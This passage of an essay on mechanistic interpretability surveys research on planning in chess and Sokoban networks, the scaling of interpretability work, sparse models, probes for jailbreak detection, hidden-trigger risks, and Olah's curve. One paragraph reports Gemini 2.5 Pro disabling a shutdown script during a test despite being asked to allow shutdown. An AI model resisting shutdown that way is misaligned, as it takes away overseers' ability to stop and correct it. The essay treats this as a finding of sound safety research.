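An agent can play CoinRun well by reacting to what is on the screen, so the game is a weak test of whether researchers can find planning. Chess is a better test. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. On its own, the network is still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token.

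The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before it chooses the first.

To find out, the team made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran both versions of the position, copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered version into the original, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered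 the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the team had altered, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to identify the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

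Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions. They don't show what algorithm it uses, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

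Researchers who find a plan inside a network still can't be sure what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles, nearly half of them ending in checkmate, in which the network favoured the winning move at some earlier layer but not in its final output. The signs of look-ahead were all still present, though somewhat weaker. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles called for a sacrifice. When the team adjusted the activations to make the network respond less to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

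Sandmann and colleagues can't say precisely how the network implements this preference for safety. As with the irritation in Filan's argument, researchers can locate the preference's effects and even weaken it, but can't yet write it out as an algorithm.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

Researchers have explained much more of a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is convolutional, has about 1.29 million parameters and keeps a memory from one move to the next. Before each move it runs its three layers three times. It learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or planning program.

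*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the directions in which the agent would next step onto it and next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form routes that mostly connect boxes to targets. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computes, and the network replaces any that turn out to be blocked. The team could steer the agent onto a different route by editing the activations.

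In parallel work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent moved it in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if at least one alternative direction worked. The agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changes 60 per cent faster while it paces, which suggests that it learned in training to gain time for planning.

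Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found that they did not need probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory by hand and found that 59 store pieces of a route. For instance, a "push right" channel is active at the squares from which the agent plans to push a box to the right.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box and a target are at opposite ends of a corridor. The network activates the channel for the right direction next to the box and next to the target. Its filters then spread this activation to neighbouring squares, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two parts of the route meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes for the same box remain, they suppress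 each other and the stronger one survives.

Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The team also made the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. With that change, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

For this network, Filan was right about planning. The algorithm is clear enough to explain in a paragraph, and because the explanation comes from the weights, it applies to every puzzle, while an attribution graph of a language model applies to one prompt. The method was also close to the original work on InceptionV1, since somebody looked at every channel. Still, the team calls the explanation partial, and 21 of the channels have no label. The network is also unusually easy to study, because its channels line up with the squares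 of the board and a plan shows up as a trail of active squares, whereas a plan to write a program or negotiate a contract has no such map.

Memory may also make an agent's planning harder to study. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents with and without memory, using roughly equal amounts of compute. The agents with memory did best with two to four layers, while those without it benefited from more. This suggests that an agent with memory can spread its planning over several moves. If so, a tool that examines one move at a time will show only part of that planning.

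### Has anyone located a goal?

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and reading it may not reveal the goal those actions serve. Someone who reads a plan to run to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level still doesn't know whether the agent is trying to reach the coin or the wall, so they can't predict what it will do when the coin and the wall are in different places.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for parts of a goal inside an agent's network, with little success. They trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, but editing the network through this probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended in at most 13.2 per cent of cases. They also looked for a number in the network that represented how good each plan was, but didn't find one.

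In 2025 the team argued that the path channels do this job themselves. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles contribute negative activation, both spread along the routes, and the network usually takes the route with the stronger activation. On this account the network has learned its own way of valuing routes, which differs slightly from the training reward. That reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the activation along a long route is no weaker than along a short one. The network generally takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

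That conclusion is reasonable if a goal is whatever an agent's plans aim at. The weights show that routes start from boxes and from squares with the colour of a target, so a researcher could probably predict what this agent would head for if the targets looked different or something else shared their colour. Researchers could not make such a prediction from the analysis of CoinRun. But the team found how the agent scores routes towards coloured squares, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a goal that isn't visible in the input, such as making a profit or winning someone's approval.

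The most capable agents are now language models, and Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal at all. Part of such an agent's goal comes from the instructions in its prompt, so its weights may contain nothing as fixed as the Sokoban network's response to targets. Studies of language models have found something similar to the chess results. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer could be read from a model's middle layers but the late layers overrode it, in one case because the prompt contained false examples and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. An auditor who found a harmless plan in the middle layers of such a model could still be wrong about what it would do.

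## Would the work of understanding a network grow faster than the network?

The Sokoban agent was small enough for a team to inspect all 96 of its memory channels by hand. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so researchers explain it one answer at a time. Whether anyone will explain a large model as a whole depends partly on how fast the work grows. Developers can plan for the work if a network ten times as large takes ten times as much, but if it takes a hundred times as much, each new generation of models will be further beyond what they can explain.

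### What counts as understanding a whole network

Daniel Filan's mechanistic transparency is the strictest version of the goal. In 2018 he proposed building tools that produce pseudocode for a trained network, an outline of its algorithm that developers could read without running the network. A step could be as broad as "detect cats" as long as it had its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces someone could understand with pen and paper within an hour.

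The pseudocode had to be faithful: if somebody replaced every step with its own expansion, all the way down, they should end up with the original network, or one so similar that the differences didn't matter. The steps also had to be understandable. Describing a 256-layer classifier as "apply the first 128 layers, then apply the other 128" is faithful but doesn't help anyone understand it. Filan wanted the description to start with edge detectors, move on to floppy ears and textures, and end with a judgement about the picture.

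Filan set such a high standard to catch dangerous behaviour that no test would trigger. A system trained in 2020, for instance, would never have seen the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. It could in principle behave well until it saw them. Explaining its answers to ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal this, but complete pseudocode would include the step that checks for the factors.

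Matthew Barnett suggested a test for this kind of understanding in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it with only a pen and blank paper. A person could pass this test with Monte Carlo tree search, a method Go programs use to explore possible moves, though a single move might take ages. They would fail after spending the same hours looking at a network's weights, because nobody can memorize millions of numbers or work out from the numbers alone how the network produces its output.

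A commenter objected that a large decision tree fails Barnett's test too. Each step in a decision tree is a simple yes-or-no question, but nobody could remember thousands of them, so simple parts are not enough if there are too many. For a whole network, the test is harder to pass than Filan's conditions, which allow different people to understand different parts.

### Wei Dai's two doubts

Wei Dai doubted that the pseudocode of a capable system would ever be readable. Programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. Dai once rewrote some file-compression code from scratch to fix a bug that Dai couldn't work out, and the new code was slower but easier to follow. Training a network for capability alone doesn't reward being easy to follow. Dai guessed that a human-level AGI produced this way would have so many modules, with so many interactions, that no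 team could understand it. It would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process.

The work of understanding a network could grow faster than the network because its parts interact. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 2,000 parts has 1,999,000, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. Modules would greatly reduce the number of pairs. If the 1,000 parts form 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only as wholes, there are 4,500 pairs within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 in all.

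Developers could try to train for readability as well as capability, but Dai expected this to be much harder and perhaps impossible. People would have to judge readability repeatedly during training, which is expensive, and readable systems might perform worse, as Dai's own code had.

Filan hoped to avoid the first of these problems by finding a simple, computable quantity that made networks easier to understand, and rewarding it in training. Barnett described an early attempt by Mike Wu and others, who penalized a network for being hard to imitate with a small decision tree. Training took nearly twice as long, and the tree agreed with the network 85 to 90 per cent of the time. A commenter asked how anyone was supposed to interpret the network the rest of the time. This is a serious problem for safety because a fault that appears only in unusual cases could lie entirely in the remaining 10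 to 15 per cent.

Dai also wondered whether developers could train an AGI as separate modules and use Filan's approach only on the small ones that mattered most for safety. Filan feared this would fail because nobody would be sure how to combine many small modules into an AGI, and a few large modules would be hard to interpret.

### The cost of understanding one image classifier

In their 2020 discussion, Rohin Shah told Filan that Olah's team had spent years on one image classifier and was perhaps getting close to understanding it. He said people's time already made up more than 99 per cent of the cost of an image classifier that people understood in Filan's sense.

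By Shah's rough calculation, the share is even higher. Training a network on ImageNet cost about $50. Ten person-years of research at $250,000 a year cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. Shah thought including the cost of data collection might reduce this ratio tenfold, and his other corrections would change it by a factor of two at most. Filan objected that the first attempt at anything is unusually expensive, and that later researchers would know what to look for.

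A high ratio would matter less if it stayed the same or fell as networks grew. Shah thought the work might grow in proportion to the network in the best case, where networks were "nice and modular". He expected it to grow faster, because even if the modules existed, people might struggle to find them.

Filan replied that the cost of training also grows faster than the network. A study of language models had found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as C^−0.05 when computing cost C is the only limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is. If both formulas describe the same model, then

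C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, so C ∝ N^1.6

On this estimate, a network with twice as many parameters costs about three times as much to train, so the work of understanding it could also triple without taking up a larger share of the total cost. Filan wasn't sure the two formulas could be combined this way. Shah found the estimate reasonable but still doubted that the work would grow so slowly.

Much depends on how fast the work of understanding grows with the network, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose training a model costs 1 unit and understanding it costs 99. The model and its training cost then both grow 1,000-fold, while automation makes the work of understanding 10,000 times cheaper.

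| Growth of the work | Training | Understanding | Understanding as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the model | 1,000 | 99 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 9.9 | about 1% |
| With the square of the model's size | 1,000 | 99 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 9,900 | about 91% |

If the model grows another 1,000-fold without further automation, the first share stays at about 1 per cent and the second rises to 99.99 per cent. But the work can grow quadratically and still be a small share of the total. If Filan's estimate is right, a 1,000-fold rise in training cost allows only about 75 times as many parameters. The work would then grow about 5,600-fold and, after automation, make up about 5 per cent of the total. Nobody has measured how fast the work actually grows, partly because nobody has fully explained several networks of different sizes.

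### Laptops and the Linux kernel

Groups of people understand some things that are far too complicated for any one person. Shah had used a laptop to show how hard mechanistic transparency would be, since he didn't know in detail how one worked, even with his training in computer science. Filan answered that laptop companies understand their products well enough, because different people understand different subsystems and how they fit together. Shah gave up the example but kept his argument, because engineers had developed laptops over many years and understood the parts as they went along. He thought a network trained all at once was more like a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had built one. Developers could build a network from small modules that they already understood, but he expected such a network to be much less competitive.

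Olah's comparison with the Linux kernel has the same weakness. Programmers can find out what any part of the kernel does, even though it has tens of millions of lines, but people wrote it for other people to maintain. Olah was betting that networks learn features meaningful enough to make their code readable too, without anyone having written it for that purpose.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Dai asked in what sense such code could be faithful, given that a network does continuous arithmetic and ordinary code works in discrete steps. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, proposed that the readable version should be able to replace the original network "with no impact on final accuracy". He would let researchers round weights and remove any that made no difference, but would not accept an approximation of the network. Goh added that people can understand numerical algorithms as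 well as discrete ones. One example is SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding matching points in different pictures.

This standard is demanding, but it could still miss the cases that worried Filan, because accuracy is an average. A replacement that behaved differently on one input in a million, such as the factors of RSA-2048, would have almost the same accuracy as the original.

### Training networks to be readable

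Filan thought that networks might be made readable with little or no loss of performance, partly because a paper had argued that many different models can do about equally well on a task, in which case some of them might be understandable. Shah replied that there are also many NBA players, "meaning that ones who are short can be found". Filan looked it up and found Muggsy Bogues, who was 1.60 metres tall and played until 2001.

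Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later ran a more direct test in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which limited the interactions that worried Dai. A computer can easily count zeros, so sparsity is the kind of simple quantity that Filan had hoped to find.

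The team tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making its answers much worse. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

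A second circuit detects whether the model is inside a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The team therefore predicted that a long enough list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so understanding the circuit helped the researchers learn about a failure in networks they had not trained to be readable.

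Researchers can therefore train for readability and capability together, at least on a small scale, but the resulting models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary ones, both in training and in use. In 2020 Shah had said that a hundredfold increase would be prohibitive, and Filan had agreed that it was probably somewhat too much. Each circuit that the team interpreted by hand also took roughly a day of a researcher's time, and the team had chosen those tasks because they looked simple.

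Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But larger sparse models offered a better combination of capability and readability than smaller ones, which one wouldn't expect if the problem simply got worse with size. To save money, the team suggests explaining only part of an ordinary model's behavior, by training a sparse model to mirror it on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

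### Automatic labels and DeepMind's change of direction

Most researchers have kept to ordinary networks and tried to automate the human work. Since 2023 they have used language models to label neurons and features. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. Researchers check the description by having a model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will respond to other passages, and comparing the predictions with the real activations. A computer can do this for millions of features.

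Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that high scores on this test can be misleading. The usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose 990 of 1,000 features have clear descriptions, but the other ten are active often enough to account for half of all activity. The average is 99 per cent, although half of the activity has no explanation. Descriptions of features also leave out how the features interact, which was Dai's main concern.

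Shah was one of the researchers on the DeepMind team, which wanted to know whether the features from sparse autoencoders were good enough to be useful. They chose the task of recognizing harmful requests, including requests with "jailbreaks", which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The rival method was a linear probe, which calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the model's activations, w is a list of weights, b is an offset and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers train w and b on examples that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless.

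The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of jailbreak. A probe also did worse when the team trained it on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder was probably losing relevant information. By Goh's standard, that makes the autoencoder a poor starting point for a complete explanation.

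The test was somewhat unfair to the autoencoder, because a probe detects one thing that researchers chose in advance, while an autoencoder is supposed to find things nobody thought to look for. The autoencoder did this once, when its features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well.

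On the question of how much work is needed, the probe's success matters more than the autoencoder's failure. A probe needs only one weight for each number in x, so it still takes little compute as models grow. Developers can therefore learn a few things about a very large model without explaining all of it, as long as they know what to look for.

The Google DeepMind team drew a similar conclusion about its own work. It first cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would also stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose narrower problems on which it could measure progress. Researchers would start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model questions, training probes or reading its written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those failed.

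In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, was solving maths problems in a test where it would have to shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they had explained the behaviour without examining any of the model's neurons.

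According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach", and Shah was right about many of the post's points well before the rest of the team. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", as Robert Wiblin put it when introducing an interview with him.

This change of mind is striking because the researchers had spent years on the ambitious approach and had good reason to want it to work. But it supports Shah's practical conclusion more than his prediction about growth. The team was disappointed with its progress and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents. It did not measure how the work of understanding a network grows with the network's size, and it doesn't rule out that more time and investment would bring success.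 One commenter thought the whole field seemed to have given up on deep scientific understanding. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements.

### Can a terabyte fit into a paragraph?

Other critics think complete explanations are the wrong goal in principle. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists would learn little about tomorrow's weather by trying to follow every molecule in the atmosphere.

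The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by more than a billion to one. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Compression also tends to remove rare cases, where many of the risks are.

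This is a good argument against short explanations of everything a model does, but Olah had never promised a short one. Code as long as the Linux kernel is roughly a million times longer than a paragraph. An explanation can also leave out much of what a model has memorized. A developer can understand that a model looks up state capitals without reading the list. But the developer must then trust that the list contains nothing strange, so the point about rare cases still applies.

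AI Frontiers also cites the labour behind a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Attribution graphs have since made explanations much quicker to produce, though only for single prompts and not reliably. Nobody knows how many explanations it would take to cover a whole model.

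In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to sceptics in general, including those who think that faithful explanations must become uselessly complex as systems grow. Potts writes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. But people designed only the training process, not the algorithms it produced, which is why Shah compared a trained network to a laptop from the sky. Researchers still have a huge advantage over biologists because they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. This makes each experiment easier, but it doesn't limit how many they will need.

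Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop this method and so has a stake in it. Like DeepMind's probes, it can answer a particular question about a large model without first explaining all of its parts.

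### Handing the work to AI agents

Shah's calculation assumed that people would do most of the work. By 2026 researchers were giving more of it to agents based on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, describes agents that choose among tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits, apply them to a model, and decide what to try next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that looks for features and can propose, test and revise explanations of them, which goes well beyond automatic labelling.

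If agents can do all of this reliably, understanding a model will mostly take computing power, as training one already does. A 10,000-fold reduction in human labour would then be more plausible than it would have seemed in 2020. Agents could also work on many parts of a network at once, and they would not need an explanation short enough for a person to remember.

It is hard to tell how reliable interpretability agents are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied an agent that designs its own experiments to explain circuits in language models. Its explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but closer examination showed that this agreement was a poor measure of the agent's performance. An agent might, for example, give the expected answer because it had read about the circuit in training. For a circuit that nobody has explained before, there is no human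 answer to compare with.

It is also unclear whether agents benefit from looking inside the network rather than only testing its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current mechanistic tools do not give them clear gains. These tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The extra labour from agents has therefore not yet made this kind of analysis worthwhile, and the survey treats designing tools that would help them as an open problem.

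Filan had written in 2020 that a machine learning system should not do the analysis unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it. They might be able to do this in stages, with each verified system helping to check a more capable one. People would then have to understand only the first system fully without help, but any mistake they made there could carry over into every later check.

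## Do more capable models use concepts people can understand?

Even if AI agents did all the work of inspecting a large network, someone would still have to understand what they found. A label like "fur texture" is useful because people already have a concept of fur, but a more capable model might use categories that people don't have.

### Olah's curve

Olah often used a graph, which Hubinger reproduced in 2019, to explain how he expected the interpretability of models to change as they became stronger. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices, for instance, might add $3,000 for every square metre, and anyone can see what that number means. The curve then falls. Olah theorized that middling models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything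 real. With stronger models the curve rises again, and it peaks around human-level performance, where the concepts are crisp and familiar. After that it falls for good, because the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability was that he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker classifier from 2012. He was only guessing about the final fall. A commenter asked where on the curve he would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go far better than any person. Olah replied that it must have abstractions human players lack, but that even ordinary image classifiers have abstractions people lack, and had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with some effort. So by "alien" he meant concepts that are very useful to anyone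 who masters them, but that take more and more work to master.

Rohin Shah independently reached a similar view, which he described in a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, a research group. He expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they started using human concepts. Sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find better concepts that are alien to us, but he thought a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use ones we could understand. People could then have that system work on the problem of still stronger ones. Nobody knows how to measure "ten times as intelligent", so this is a guess that AI systems able to help will arrive before ones people can't understand. It is also in tension with Shah's statement to Filan a year later that he expected particular difficulty with systems that were better than people at their task.

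If the curve is right, interpretability will work best around when developers build the first AGI. Hubinger thought this would be pretty useful, as long as capabilities grow gradually. A sudden jump could take developers straight from models with confused concepts to models with alien ones.

### Do people have to be smarter than the model?

Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that deeply understanding what a model is thinking probably requires being much smarter than the model. If so, people's understanding of models would start to decline well before the models reached human level, where Olah expected it to be best.

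Studies of InceptionV1 and AlexNet can't settle this disagreement, because Olah and Christiano would both have expected some success in understanding those networks. The people who studied them were far more intelligent than either network and could easily do the networks' task, which was naming the objects in photographs.

Christiano's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of understanding, since students can follow proofs they could never have found. The claim is more plausible for a system's reasoning as a whole. Someone who can follow each step may still not know why the system took that step instead of another, or what it would do in a different situation, and an auditor needs to know both.

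Filan raised a different problem in a 2020 review of Hubinger's post. Even if a network uses familiar concepts, researchers may not be able to recover them from its weights and activations. Neuroscientists share most of their concepts with the people whose brains they study, but still struggle to recover the details of those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Olah's curve combines how familiar a model's concepts are with how easily researchers can find them, although the two can vary separately.

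The later success of sparse autoencoders supports Filan's distinction. These new tools found many easily named features in language models whose neurons had looked like jumbles, even though the models' concepts hadn't changed.

Filan also thought the evidence from classifiers was weak. Their concepts seemed close to human ones, but researchers can't reason about a concept with much confidence unless they know how the network constructs it. Without strong restrictions, feature visualization produces bizarre images, which he took as a sign that researchers don't really know what the neurons represent.

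### Patterns that people can't see

Olah's team treated such static as a nuisance and used penalties and random shifts to keep it out of their pictures. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presented strong evidence that the static often shows something the network uses.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For a choice between two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to point towards the right answer, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

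E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. A feature that measures the shape of the ears might score 2 on average and be robust, meaning that no invisible change to the image can lower its score by more than 0.5. A feature that measures a very fine pattern might also score 2 on average, but an invisible change might lower its score by 5. Ordinary training treats the two features alike, because they are equally good at telling cats from dogs in unaltered images.

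To test whether classifiers rely on such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat".

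They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 per cent right. If the alterations had only exploited glitches in the first classifier, the new one should have done little better than chance, which is 10 per cent.

In a stricter version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time. This version also addresses a concern about the random one, in which Gabriel Goh found that visible features leaked a little useful information. The table includes results for a simplified version of ImageNet.

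| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Real photographs of cats must therefore contain patterns that people can't see but that help identify cats, and ordinary classifiers learn to use them. Classifiers with different designs seem to learn many of the same patterns, since an image altered to fool one often fools another. Olah's team may have been right that different networks learn analogous features, but some of those features would be invisible to people.

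"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" found that ordinary image classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see. This fits poorly with Olah's curve, which predicted such alien features only in much more capable models. It is also a problem for feature visualization, because a penalty that makes the pictures look natural may hide patterns that the network depends on. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Fixing this would require changing how models are trained, for instance by teaching a network to ignore changes that people can't see.

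Others have argued that the patterns are less alien than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are connected to patterns people recognize. A researcher might be able to understand such a feature as a fragment of something familiar. Other fragile features respond to accidental regularities in a dataset that are unconnected to anything recognizable in the picture, though a person might easily understand one once somebody had found it.

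### An overseer that stays ahead

Christiano did not think his objection was fatal, because people might stay ahead of the models they train by using amplification, his proposed method for making an overseer more capable. In a simple version, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to do what the group did. The person works with copies of the new system to oversee the next one, and so on.

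If this works, the overseer of each model is a person with many assistants, and the group is smarter than the model. Christiano thought the interpretability work of the time, which studied models less capable than the researchers, could then remain relevant as AI improved. Hubinger similarly thought that the last part of Olah's curve falls only because the curve is for an unaided human, and that with an amplified overseer it might level off or keep rising.

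The reply assumes that assistants can divide up the work of understanding a model. One can report what a feature responds to and another what it affects, but this may not help with a concept that makes sense only as a whole. The reply also assumes that each new model is only modestly more capable than the last, and that the assistants are honest and competent.

Even if amplification works, the person at the top may not understand the model's concepts. They may only receive a summary from assistants who do, much as a minister relies on scientific advisers. That may be enough for an audit, but the audit would then depend on people being able to trust the assistants' translation instead of understanding the concepts themselves. For patterns like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, people would have little choice but to trust it, because another network can detect the patterns easily and a person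 can't see them.

### Nine image classifiers

Olah based his comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet on his own impressions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could understand the units of nine image classifiers. The oldest and smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. The researchers had some reason to expect the bigger models' units to be easier to understand, since a model with more units has less need to use one unit to represent several things.

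The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model and recruited participants online. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either real photographs or feature visualizations. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who realized that the unit responds to fur, for example, would choose the photograph with fur in it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

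The team collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed all its quality checks. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. None of the other models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were slightly harder, although most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Feature visualizations helped people less than real photographs did for every model the team compared, and they tended to help less with more accurate models.

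Even the 80 per cent score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualizations they came close to chance. People had learned to recognize the images that activated a unit most strongly, but not much about how it responded to others.

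One classifier in the study had been trained to resist adversarial changes, and its feature visualizations were much more helpful than those of an ordinary network with the same design. This result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account well, because a network that ignores patterns people can't see has fewer of them for a picture to leave out.

The study is good evidence against the idea that classifiers become easier to read simply by becoming more accurate, but it doesn't refute the whole curve. The study didn't include AlexNet, so Olah's original comparison remains untested. InceptionV1 was already close to human accuracy on ImageNet by one common measure, so a defender of the curve could place all nine models around the peak. The team also tested single units, using methods that other researchers had developed mostly on InceptionV1, and a bigger network might have clearer concepts spread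 across many units.

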